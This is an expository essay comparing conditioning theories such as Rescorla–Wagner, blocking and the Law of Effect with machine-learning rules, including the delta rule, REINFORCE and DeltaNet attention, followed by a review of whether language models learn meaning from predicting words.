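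Phobias seem to offer more dramatic evidence, because people can go on fearing spiders they know are harmless. Kenneth Hugdahl and Arne Öhman produced a similar effect in the laboratory in 1977. They paired certain pictures with shocks, then told some of the participants that the shocks were over. In those participants, the skin response to circles and triangles stopped at once, but the response to snakes and spiders continued.

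This could mean that beliefs don't affect learned links to some kinds of danger. But Lovibond, Siddle and Bond proposed in 1993 that the threat of shock strengthens reactions that people already have to snakes and spiders. If so, some of the response did not come from the pairing. The single-process theorist can also say that people with phobias hold conflicting beliefs. Someone may sincerely say that spiders are harmless and still think, when one is a few inches away, that it might bite. That is plausible for some people, but the defence is weak if the only evidence for the second belief is the fear it is supposed to explain.

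People's likes and dislikes are also slow to change after a correction. When Peters and Gawronski delayed telling people which descriptions to reverse, people's quick reactions in one study changed less than their considered ratings. This could be because their first belief lasted or because the pairing left a link behind, but it shows that a correction can change what people say they think without removing all of the pairing's effect.

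Yet a liking that persists is not always good evidence for links. Sweldens, Corneille and Yzerbyt (2014) note in *The Role of Awareness in Attitude Formation Through Evaluative Conditioning* that people often go on liking something just as much after repeatedly seeing it without the pleasant thing that used to come with it. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the link should weaken each time this happens. But a belief need not change, because someone who has learned that a stranger is kind has no reason to think less of them when they later appear alone.

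### Learning without trying to

People also pick up regularities that nobody has asked them to look for, which psychologists call statistical learning. If blocking depends on reasoning, it should be hard to find in this kind of learning, because people have little explicit knowledge to reason from. Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning*, tested this with pictures of everyday objects. One or two objects appeared, then another, and participants only had to say whether the last object was electronic. They did not know that the first objects always predicted the last one.

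In the first experiment, 50 people saw object A before X, and later saw A and B together before X. A control pair, C and D, came before Y. In the test, people saw B or D alone, followed by either the usual object or a different one. If A had blocked learning about B, the usual object should have sped people up less after B than after D. Instead, it sped them up by 19 milliseconds after B and 8 milliseconds after D, and the 8-millisecond gain could have been chance. Nazlı and colleagues suggest that people paid more attention to B because it was new and they already knew about A.

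A second experiment, with 50 other people, reversed the training order, showing A and B together first and A alone afterwards. This time blocking occurred. The benefit was zero after B and 10 milliseconds after D, as if seeing A alone had led people to give B less credit. When asked later which pairs belonged together, people were right 50% of the time for B and 53% for D, which is no better than guessing.

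Neither theory easily explains these results. The original Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts blocking in the first experiment, where there was none. It doesn't predict blocking in the second, because it doesn't let a cue's strength change while the cue is absent. Later versions of the rule allow such changes. Reasoning could produce the second result, but only from knowledge that people could not use when asked directly. A short recognition test may miss weak knowledge, though, and in the first experiment people answered correctly about 57% to 59% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

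McLaren and colleagues found clearer competition between cues in another task with hidden regularities. People pressed a key to show which of two circles had filled in. For some, the colour of a square shown just beforehand helped to predict the circle, and they learned to use it. Others could also predict the circle from the last two circles to fill in, and they learned this sequence but not the colours. Neither group could pick out the useful colours afterwards, so it is unlikely that anyone had deliberately ignored them.

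### Two processes or one?

McLaren and colleagues think people have one system that forms links and another that reasons with propositions. Their first argument comes from the sea slug *Aplysia*, which learns through changes in the connections between its sensory and motor neurons. Evolution has therefore produced associative learning at least once, and it would be surprising if humans had none of it. This makes a link-forming system in humans plausible, but human reasoning must also run on neurons, so we can't tell from the wiring alone which system produced a given response.

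Their better argument uses a test that came out of a conversation with the psychologist David Shanks. The experimenter describes the design of an experiment to people and asks what they would expect to learn from it. If people who go through the trials behave differently from those expectations, and as a theory of links predicts, reasoning is a less likely explanation.

One design that passes this test was first used with rats. Cue A signalled two shocks, and then A and B together signalled only one. Someone reasoning about this would conclude that B prevents a shock. But the rats came to fear B, more than did rats that had received one shock throughout. Mackintosh's theory of attention had predicted this, because the change in the number of shocks keeps B worth attending to. Le Pelley, Oakeshott and McLaren found a similar effect in people who learned over many trials which foods caused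 allergic reactions, but not in people who read a summary of the same facts.

In another experiment, people learned to press one key for a slightly lighter green and another for a slightly darker one. Those who worked out the rule did best with very light and very dark greens, where the rule is easiest to apply. Those who could not state a rule did better than chance only with shades just beyond the training shades, and got worse again further out. Pigeons show the same pattern as this second group. A theory of links explains it by assuming that each response spreads to similar shades, so the tendencies to press each key differ most just beyond the training shades.

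In reply to earlier arguments of this kind, Mitchell and colleagues argued that a single propositional process still fits the evidence better. People can reason badly, forget what they have seen, or use rules they can't put into words, so we can't infer an associative link from an irrational result alone. They also objected that dual-process theorists had not described their two systems clearly enough to test. This complaint is fair, because no result can count against a theory that treats any sensible response as reasoning and any foolish one as association.

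A response learned from a pairing would count against the single-process theory if it grew stronger as people's belief that the outcome was coming grew weaker. Lovibond and Mitchell treated Perruchet's result as a threat to the theory for this reason, and then looked for evidence of priming. If the effect survived every control for recent puffs and key presses, it would be strong evidence against the theory. Defenders could protect the theory by explaining each such result with a belief that nobody can measure, but that would make the theory harder to refute.

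Dual-process theorists would have to give up the second process if its predictions kept failing. For example, the trend in Perruchet's procedure should weaken when signals predict perfectly, and there should be effects that people learn from trials but would not expect from a description. So far the first prediction has held for response speed but failed for blinks. The second has had some successes, mostly in laboratories whose members already favoured two processes.

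### How much does not depend on belief?

In the blink experiments, when people could easily tell the signals apart, they blinked on 65% of trials with the signal for a puff and 34% with the safe one, in line with what they expected. As a rough comparison, a recent puff raised blinking by only about 5 percentage points across the first experiment as a whole. Links could also have contributed to the larger difference, but Weidemann and colleagues cite earlier evidence that expectation helps cause it. Together with the effects of instructions and the studies of awareness, this suggests that what adults learn in a typical conditioning experiment depends mostly on what they notice and believe.

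That some responses don't follow belief is well established, since blinks and expectations in Perruchet's procedure have moved in opposite directions in several laboratories. Learned links are probably part of the reason, but this isn't settled. The effects that best support such links are small, and priming, inattention or poor reasoning can explain many of these effects. Phobias show that a response can resist belief far more strongly outside the laboratory, but there it is harder to tell a learned link from a belief that the person can't give up.

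## In what sense is machine learning conditioning?

Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate system that learns by strengthening links. Some machines certainly learn this way, because engineers wrote their learning rules. One of these rules is twelve years older than the Rescorla–Wagner rule and matches it almost exactly.

### The delta rule

In 1960 the engineers Widrow and Hoff described a way to train a simple artificial neuron. The neuron multiplies each input, xᵢ, by a weight, wᵢ, and adds up the results to get its output. After each example, every weight changes by what engineers now call the delta rule:

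Δwᵢ = η(t − Σwx)xᵢ

Here t is the correct output and η sets the size of the change. Suppose each input is 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent. If w is the cue's associative strength, t is λ and η is αβ, this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV). The neuron therefore shows blocking too.

Sutton and Barto (1987), in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, say they pointed out the match in 1981. They call the rules "nearly identical" and find this unsurprising, because animals and engineers face similar problems of prediction. One small difference is that Rescorla and Wagner let each cue have its own learning rate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the Rescorla–Wagner rule is temporal-difference learning with γ set to zero, so later rewards have no weight.

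The delta rule is a simple case of gradient descent. *Keeping it simple* (2020) explains that the rule works to reduce the average squared error. If the loss on one example is ½(t − Σwx)², its slope with respect to wᵢ is −(t − Σwx)xᵢ, and a small step in the opposite direction gives the rule.

Pretraining a language model corrects errors in a similar way. The network computes a score for every possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. If the loss is −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct word, gradient descent pushes that word's score up in proportion to 1 − p. When the text continues "burned her hand", 1 − p is 0.99 if the model gave "hand" a probability of 0.01, and 0.5 if it gave 0.5. If the model gave the correct word a probability of 1, there would be no push. Similarly, Kamin's rats learned little about a new light when they already expected the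 shock that followed it.

### REINFORCE and the Law of Effect

The delta rule needs the correct output for each example, whereas Thorndike's cats found out only whether the door had opened. A basic rule for learning from a score alone is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992:

θ ← θ + α(R − b)∇log π(a)

θ stands for the network's weights, and π(a) for the probability the network gave to the action it took. ∇log π(a) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. R is the reward, b is a baseline, often the average reward, and α is the learning rate. The action becomes more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

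Suppose a network chooses between actions A and B, and its probability of choosing A, π(A), is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a number adjusted by learning. At the start z is 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The network chooses A and gets a reward of 1. The baseline is 0.5 and the learning rate is 1. The slope of log π(A) with respect to z is 1 − π(A), or 0.5, so z rises by 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability of A is now about 0.56. If the reward had been 0, z would have fallen by 0.25 and the probability of A to about 0.44.

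The baseline makes learning steadier. If A always earns 1 and B always earns nothing, choosing either one at the start raises z by 0.25. Choosing B raises z because B earned less than the baseline and so becomes less likely. Without the baseline, z would rise by 0.5 after A and stay the same after B. The average change would still be 0.25, but the steps would vary more. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives this as the reason for subtracting a baseline when training language models, since widely fluctuating rewards make training unstable.

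REINFORCE follows the Law of Effect closely. Like the food in Thorndike's account, the reward only sets the size and direction of the change in the learner, so the network need never receive it as input. This leaves open whether a model can come to pursue reward as a goal. The baseline, which has no counterpart in Thorndike's law, is closer to Rescorla and Wagner's idea that the effect of an outcome depends on what the learner expected.

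For a language model, the action is usually a whole answer, so a single score affects every word in it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes modern methods as REINFORCE with additions, such as a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. Training starts from that model, so the reward can only strengthen answers the model already gives sometimes. Thorndike's cats also started with movements they could already make, such as clawing and licking.

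Learning from reward resembles learning from examples. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) shows that, when no reward is negative, a REINFORCE step is the same as training the model to predict its own answers, with each answer weighted by its reward. Pretraining also trains the model to predict text, but people wrote most of that text and nobody scores it.

### Conditioning inside attention

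*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) looks for conditioning in the memory that a language model uses while it processes its input. This memory depends on attention, which lets each word draw on earlier words. For every word, the network computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, the content stored under that label. A later word produces a query, and attention returns mainly the values whose keys resemble the query. A key can therefore act as a cue, and a value as an outcome.

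Ordinary attention, called softmax attention, keeps every earlier key and value and returns a weighted average of the values. Some newer designs save memory by compressing the past into a table of fixed size, S. The simplest of these, linear attention, adds each new pair to the table even if the table already predicted the value. It learns from pairing alone, as early theorists thought animals did. A design called DeltaNet adds only what the table failed to predict:

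S ← S + βk(v − v̂)

Here k is the key, v is the value, v̂ is the value the table already predicts from the key, and β is the learning rate. Qiao proves that this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, except that the outcome is a list of numbers instead of a single number.

Qiao first calculated how much blocking each rule should produce. Cue A appears with an outcome eight times, and then A and B appear together with it eight times. With a learning rate of 0.3, the earlier training on A cuts DeltaNet's response to B by 94% but doesn't change linear attention's. The 94% is 1 − 0.7⁸, the share of the outcome that A already predicts when B first appears.

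Real networks learn their own keys, which overlap, so these calculations might not hold after training. Qiao therefore trained small networks to recall pairs of items, then put them through new conditioning procedures. The table shows results for networks with one layer. A blocking index of zero means no blocking. For re-pairing, a cue appeared five times with one outcome and then five times with a different one.

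| Type of attention | Blocking index | Old outcome remaining after re-pairing | Response lost in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 0.26 | 7% | 14% |
| Linear | 0.02 | 69% | 0.3% |
| Softmax | 0.01 | 68% | 94% |

DeltaNet showed blocking and the other two showed almost none, as the calculations predict. DeltaNet also replaced most of the old outcome with the new one, while the others mixed the two. If a text describes a stove as on and later as off, a DeltaNet-style layer should mostly overwrite the information that it was on.

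The extinction results fit the theory badly. In Qiao's calculations DeltaNet lost 97% of its response, but the trained networks lost only 14%, and they lost 9% even when unrelated pairs replaced the extinction trials. The Rescorla–Wagner rule therefore predicts the direction of the effects in a trained network better than their size.

To test for renewal, Qiao trained a cue alongside one context marker, extinguished it alongside another, and then brought back the first marker. In softmax networks, the response recovered by 39% with one layer and 44% with two, beyond what the separate effects of cue and marker would add up to. Of 21 networks with error-correcting rules like DeltaNet's, 18 showed no such recovery. Rats show both renewal and blocking, whereas softmax attention shows only renewal, and DeltaNet shows blocking but usually not renewal.

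Softmax attention matches no classical rule because it has no associative strength to update. It keeps every earlier pair, like a record of individual trials, and computes a new weighted average for each query. Extinction adds pairs to this record without erasing the old ones, which get more weight when the original context returns.

Qiao also compared DeltaNet with MesaNet, which finds the best fit to all the pairs so far. After A and B have appeared together with an outcome, each predicts half of it. If A then appears with the outcome without B, DeltaNet leaves B's prediction at one half, but MesaNet lowers it almost to zero. People in Nazlı and colleagues' second experiment also seemed to give B less credit after seeing A without B. MesaNet shows that a learner can revise its estimate for an absent cue by refitting old data, without reasoning in words.

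These results concern in-context learning, so they don't show how gradient descent changes a network's weights. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026), a set of memory tests for language models, assumes that current models "lack true conditioning" because they can't form lasting associations from feedback. That fairly describes a model whose weights stay fixed, but not one in training. Qiao's networks also had only one or two layers, and Qiao did not test whether large models that combine softmax attention with error-correcting layers, such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, behave the same way.

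### Blocking in what agents value

Something like blocking also occurs when reward changes a network's weights. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object in small mazes. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained with one goal object, and others with two in succession. Brown and Young then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one each agent reached first.

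Agents still favoured features of their first goal after training on a second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and they learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent that trained on another red shape before training on a red cross preferred crosses much less than an agent that trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value, and training raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to a target. Suppose the target is 1, all values start at 0, and colours and shapes are equally noticeable. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. If training then switches to a red cross, its features already add up to 0.5, so red and cross split the remaining 0.5 equally. Red ends at 0.75, cross at 0.25, and diamond stays at 0.5. Without the earlier training,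 cross would have reached 0.5.

The arithmetic is the same as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Like that rule, the model predicts overshadowing, in which a learner shown two cues together associates the outcome mostly with the more noticeable one. In the mazes, the agents' preferences usually depended more on shape than on colour.

The full model correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in about 88% of the pairs that were not close to a tie, compared with 77% for a version that left out the first stage of training and 87% for a version that ignored the order of the stages. Order therefore explains little of the overall variation, although blocking depends on it. Brown and Young used only one type of network and trained each agent once. They note that networks can become harder to train over time, but this alone would not explain why agents learn less about a new feature when the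 two goals share another feature.

### Twins with the same rewards

In 1967 the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published an experiment in which pairs of dogs received electric shocks of the same number and length. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel with its head, but its partner's panel did nothing. A day later, each dog could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs with working panels learned to escape as well as dogs that had never been shocked, but most of their partners did not.

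Seligman and Maier concluded that the partners had learned that nothing they did mattered, and called this learned helplessness. In 2016 they argued instead that passivity is the default response to shocks an animal can't control, and that the dogs with control had learned to overcome it.

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) used the same arrangement, called a yoked design, with copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Unlike two dogs, which may differ from the start, two copies of a model are identical. Each copy played a game in which it chose A or B twice. One copy had a 90% chance of a reward if it chose B and then A, and a 10% chance otherwise. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. Each copy then learned a similar game with new letters.

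The copy with control learned the new game faster in all eight pairs, and its average gain was 4 percentage points larger than its twin's. It was faster even when the new game rewarded a sequence that had never been the rewarded one. Schulz also tested copies that had learned from no rewards in the first game. In that comparison, copies with control gained 3.8 points more than these, and copies without control gained only 0.6 points more, which could be chance. Control had helped and lacking it had done little harm, which fits Seligman and Maier's later explanation better than their first. Unlike the copies, however, the dogs without control did worse than dogs that had received no shocks.

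Control also changed what the copies practised. Those with control chose the rewarded sequence in 99% of games, compared with 15% for their twins. Copies that trained on the same answers without the rewards gained almost as much, so practice might explain most of the difference.

In a second experiment, Schulz wrote all the answers in advance. Both copies in a pair trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always followed B then A, while the other copy's came at random. The copy with consistent rewards learned a different task faster in all 16 pairs, by an average of 8.7 points.

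The Law of Effect doesn't predict this, because it describes which responses a reward strengthens, not how fast the learner acquires new ones. Schulz used each copy's weights to simulate its later training, and found that the advantage came from how each training step changed its answers, not from the answers it started with. Two models can therefore score the same on a test and still learn at different speeds. It is still unclear whether the rewards have to depend on the answers, or whether training only has to push the answers consistently in one direction. Schulz tested only small models on simple games.

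### Where the analogy stops

Pretraining involves no reward, so it is closer to Pavlov's pairings than to Thorndike's puzzle box. But food matters to a hungry dog whether or not the dog predicted it, whereas in pretraining the next word is used only to correct the model's prediction. Tolman's unrewarded rats may be a better comparison. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that language models can also improve at a task by exploring it without reward.

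A network can carry out a form of conditioning that was not part of its training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning problems in its input. The model could solve them, although it had been trained only to predict text. Some of its internal activity closely matched the errors in temporal-difference learning, and by altering this activity they showed that the model used it to estimate the value of actions. Gradient descent on text had produced a network that learns from reward in context, so how a model learns in context is a poor guide to how it was trained.

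The Rescorla–Wagner rule takes the tone and the light as given and changes only their strengths. In a deep network, the error also changes how the network represents its input, so training can create new cues. Some foods in Shanks and Darby's experiment caused an allergic reaction alone but not together. No two strengths can fit this, because each would have to be 1 and their sum 0. A network with an extra layer can develop a unit that responds only to the combination and cancels the predicted reaction.

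Even with fixed cues, the update rule does not determine how a learner will behave. Dawson (2008) examined the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights, which is formally equivalent to the Rescorla–Wagner model. The two can still predict different results for the same conditioning experiment because they carry out the calculation differently.

The rewards also don't determine what the learner has learned. In *Biological Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Balkenius describes rats that learned to swim through a flooded maze to reach food. When the experimenter drained the maze, they ran to the food with almost no errors. Although food had only ever followed swimming, the rats had learned something about the route.

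The same uncertainty applies to a language model's training. The same formula makes "hand" more likely after "burned her" whether the weights come to store a link between words that often occur together or information about what hot stoves do to skin.

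## Can a model learn meaning by predicting words?

In the 1950s the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. "Stove" and "oven", for example, both appear near "hot" and "kitchen". If Harris and Firth were right, a learner could learn a lot about a word's meaning from the words around it, without seeing the thing it names. Linguists call this approach distributional semantics.

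*Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2021) describes an early program, Latent Semantic Analysis, to which Landauer and Dumais gave 4.6 million words of text, split into short documents. The program counted the words in each document, then compressed the resulting table until each word had a fairly short list of numbers, called a vector. Two words get similar vectors if they appear with the same other words, even if they never appear with each other. The program did well enough to pass part of an English test for non-native speakers.

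"Horse" and "zebra" share many neighbours, such as "herd" and "gallop", so a system that only tracks which words occur together can place them close to each other. This weakens one test for telling association from meaning, which is whether fear spreads from "horse" to "zebra".

### How prediction produces vectors

Most later systems get their vectors by predicting words. In CBOW, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, the computer hides a word and estimates its probability from the words on either side:

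P(w | C) = exp(w · c) / Σ exp(w′ · c)

C is the context, and c is the average of its words' vectors. The candidate word's vector is w, and w · c is large when the two vectors point the same way. The sum runs over every word in the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Training then moves the vector of the hidden word towards its context by η(1 − P)c, where 1 − P is the prediction error. Suppose "stove", "oven" and "zebra" all start at (0, 0) with probabilities close to zero, and η is 0.5. A kitchen context with the average (1, 0) moves "stove" to about (0.5, 0), and later does the same to "oven". A safari context with the average (0, 1) moves "zebra" to about (0, 0.5). "Stove" and "oven" now have almost the same vector, although the system never used one to predict the other.

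Arithmetic on these vectors can give sensible results. For example, adding the vectors for "Vietnam" and "capital" gives one close to "Hanoi". Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, notes that CBOW solved 24% of a set of analogies about meaning, such as "brother is to sister as grandson is to what?", and 64% of a set about grammar. A related program solved 55% of the first set and 59% of the second. Some of these successes may be less impressive than they look, because a program can find an answer like "Cambodian" by picking the word nearest to "Cambodia".

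CBOW averages the vectors of the context words, so it can't distinguish "the dog bit the snake" from "the snake bit the dog". Language models take word order into account. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in simple artificial sentences. Its vectors fell into groups for nouns, for verbs that take an object and for verbs that don't, although the training data didn't label parts of speech. In current models, attention also adjusts each word's vector to its context, so "bank" gets a different vector in "she swims toward the bank" than in a sentence about loans.

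### Does meaning need a world?

Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn meaning by predicting words. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land until it can use their words correctly. If it had to find a coconut, it would not know which object to pick, however much more it practised predicting words, because it would have learned only which words go with "coconut".

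The octopus does lack something, but *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that "understanding" covers several different things. Text is enough for learning how words and ideas are related, but not for acting in the world, which also takes motor skills. Part of the dispute is therefore about how to use the word "understanding". Bender and Koller's claim that form alone gives no meaning at all goes beyond word use, and whether it is true depends on what meaning is.

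*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that the meaning of a concept lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, and that reference doesn't determine it. People understand "justice" without an object to point at, and they understand "perpetual motion machine" even though no such machine can exist. A postage stamp could be made of glass, or be a scent that intelligent ants put on their letters. It is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. On this view, a learner can recover many of the relations between concepts from text because human concepts produced the text, just as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them.

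Colour words offer some evidence for this view. Abdou and colleagues found that a model trained on text had learned much of how colours are related in human perception. Patel and Pavlick found that language models could match their colour words to real colours after a few examples. An octopus that had learned the right relations between its words might likewise need to see only a few coconuts, but it would still need to see some. Piantadosi and Hill accept that concepts learned only from text are poorer than human ones.

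People can refer to things they have never encountered, such as the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy, because other people passed the words on to them. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference in the same way. That could explain what a model's words refer to, but it explains little about what the model has learned.

Lake and Murphy think an account of word meaning also has to explain what people do with words. At dinner, someone might say "that knife is dirty" because of what they see, or "I was hoping for a butter knife" because of what they want. The listener has to work out which object the speaker means and fetch it. In 2021, models such as GPT-2 and BERT were fairly good at judging which words are similar, but nothing connected their words to perception or goals.

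Part of this objection is out of date. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that handle images as well as text, and robots that use language models to carry out physical tasks. A system with a camera and an arm can fetch the knife, but its engineers had to add those parts, so it doesn't show that predicting text would have been enough. A text model may also need to track what a speaker wants in order to predict the speaker's next words, but that is different from the model itself wanting a butter knife.

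### Does prediction force a model to represent the world?

Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that a good predictor needs meaning because its memory is limited. Someone who knows Shakespeare's sonnets can complete "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou" with "viewest". Anyone else has to work out the word from the grammar and the sense. Language models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they usually have to infer the next word too. A model continuing a story about an unplugged stove, for example, will predict better if it represents the fact that unplugged stoves cool down.

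This is a good reason to expect training to favour such representations when they arise. It doesn't guarantee that they will arise, since a model can also save memory by using superficial patterns.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model's probabilities can be used to tell when one sentence entails another. An earlier theory predicted that they could, because people avoid stating what they have already implied. The test detected entailment well above chance, so models pick up some logical relations from text. But it worked in the opposite direction from the theory, and Merrill and colleagues concluded that the theory had not properly accounted for how much people repeat themselves.

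Another argument comes from comparing models. Word vectors for different languages are arranged so similarly that programs can match the words of two languages without a dictionary. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) extends the point to vision, sound and brain activity, and argues that text alone can lead a model to much the same arrangement of meanings. A sceptic can reply that someone could line up two maps of an island without having been there. But if one map is made of photographs, lining them up shows which name belongs to which place. Søgaard calls this kind of link weak reference, because it connects words to another representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

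Titus offers a simpler explanation for much of this evidence. People use words meaningfully, so statistics about words correlate with their meaning, and a system that tracked only the statistics would often seem to understand. For example, people who read about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bhatia found that word vectors lead to the same mistake. Titus replies that words like those in Linda's description simply occur more often with "feminist".

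Titus held that a system understands only if the meanings of its internal states explain what it does. It isn't enough that researchers can extract information about meaning from the system. He thought that no model had clearly passed this test, but that experiments on a network's internal workings could in principle show that one had.

### Looking inside the network

Chen and colleagues explain why test scores can't settle the question. In their example, two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right, while the other uses Newton's formula, ignores air resistance and gets 76%. The table is more accurate, but only the formula represents how distance depends on time. Someone who thinks understanding is an ability will prefer the table, while someone who thinks it depends on internal structure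 will prefer the formula.

Researchers study a network's internal structure by training a probe, a small program, to read a particular fact from the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also change the activity and check whether the output changes to match. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) requires both kinds of evidence to conclude that a model has a world representation. Its experiments test whether a model can work out the layout of a small artificial world from its input and then use that layout for a different task. A few worked examples of the task help the model do so, which suggests that a model may have a useful representation but still need prompting to use it.

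*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) surveys earlier studies that found representations of game positions and geographical coordinates in language models. Researchers have also found that these models can fail when a task requires several steps of causal reasoning or when its structure changes.

The clearest case is still Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on records of the board game Othello. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line, so whether a move is legal depends on discs all over the board. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without being given the rules or shown a board. Freeborn (2026) recounts in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that it predicted legal moves very accurately even when the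 researchers had kept large parts of the game out of its training.

Probes classified squares as black, white or empty from the network's activity with an error rate of about 2%, but they failed on an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activity so that the probe's output matched a different board, the network's predictions shifted to moves legal on that board. This worked even for boards that no real game could produce.

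Othello-GPT seems to pass Titus's test, at least for the board, because the position its activity represents explains which moves it predicts. The experiment shows that a system trained to predict symbols can learn about more than symbols. But a list of Othello moves determines the position completely, whereas text leaves out much of what it describes, so a language model has a harder task.

### Form before meaning

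In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) compared how language models learn the form and the meaning of four rare phrases, "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". Someone who hears "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" can infer that tiny rocks are easier to lift. To test meaning, the team measured how strongly each model preferred a follow-up sentence with "easier" to one with "harder". They then replaced "let alone" with "or", to allow for any preference that didn't depend on the phrase. To test form, they checked whether models could identify ungrammatical sentences such as "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one".

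Even the smallest of the 36 models did well on form. On meaning, nearly all models with fewer than about 400 million weights did no better than chance, while a few models of around that size or larger got more than 90% right. The team also tested copies of one large model, Pythia-12b, saved at different points in its training. The model mastered the form of the phrases, and most of a general grammar test, long before it did better than chance on their meaning.

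The model's gains on meaning tended to coincide with gains in knowledge of physical relations, with a correlation of 0.48, and were almost unrelated to its gains on form. The finished model could follow "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", which absurdly implies that tiny rocks are harder to lift, so it had learned something about the phrase "let alone" as well as about rocks. However, form and meaning were tested in different ways, and some of the delay in learning meaning may come from the meaning tests being harder.

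These results count heavily against the old claim that a learner can't get grammar from statistics. Chomsky was right that people need more than sentence frames and links between words, but a network can learn richer representations from examples without anyone programming grammatical rules into it. The results don't vindicate Skinner, because nobody reinforces the network's sentences during pretraining, and its success depends on internal representations of the kind he left out of his theory.

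It also doesn't show that children learn grammar in this way, since the models that learn meaning get far more language than children do. Scivetti and colleagues also tested models trained on what they call human-scale data, about 100 million words or parts of words, and all of these failed the meaning tests. Over the training stages that the team examined, the successful Ettin models were trained on about 400 billion, or 4,000 times as much. If "let alone" were as common in the human-scale data as in Pythia's training text, that data would include fewer than 300 examples of it.

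The figure of 4,000 is only a rough guide to how much more text a model needs. When the team analysed the number of weights and the amount of training data together, only the number of weights had a clear effect, so small models might fail however much text they are trained on. Children also learn from more than text, since they see people struggle with heavy rocks and can ask what a phrase means. This suggests that text alone is a slow way to learn meaning, and that a learner can pick up a lot of grammar before it learns much about what sentences mean.

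### Do people learn a language by predicting it?

In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught 102 adults an artificial language over seven days and scanned their brains on the first day. The participants judged whether sentences were grammatical and were told after each answer whether they were right. The researchers also trained small networks of the same design on the same language. One learned to predict the next word, another learned to judge sentences from the correct answers, and a third learned to judge them from rewards. The researchers checked whether sentences that a network represented in similar ways also produced similar brain activity.

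The prediction network matched the brain scans best, even though the participants were judging sentences. At its best, the reward network judged about 96% of sentences correctly, but its representations showed no significant match with the brain. As Suppes's proof suggests, two learners can perform equally well and work differently inside. The result fits the view that people predict language while they learn it, but similar representations don't show that the brain and the network learn by the same rule.

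Yang and colleagues also tried to forecast how well each person would judge new sentences on day seven. Forecasts based on people's early answers correlated at 0.27 with their scores. Adding the brain activity that matched the feedback network raised this to 0.43, while adding the activity that matched the prediction network made no significant difference. They suggest that prediction shapes what learners have in common, and that feedback has more to do with why some do better than others.

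The evidence for the second part of this suggestion is weaker. In a direct comparison, the difference between the two forecasts was barely statistically significant, and a simpler statistical method did about equally well with either kind of brain activity. The places where the feedback network matched the brain also varied widely between training runs.

### Fractured understanding

Freeborn proposes that neural networks often understand things, but in fragments. By this definition, a system understands some property of the world if it contains a model that tracks the property, rather than just memorising examples, and can use that model to make predictions. Stable rules must also connect parts of the model to parts of the world. Understanding comes in degrees, and a system has more of it if its predictions stay accurate across a wider range of irrelevant changes.

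Freeborn trained one network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. It was trained on 60% of the possible pairs and soon got them right, but it failed on the others. Much later, it suddenly got nearly all of the others right, and its internal scores now depended on the sum of the two numbers. The network had gone from something like a look-up table to a rule. According to Freeborn, this happens only if training penalises large weights, which favours simpler solutions.

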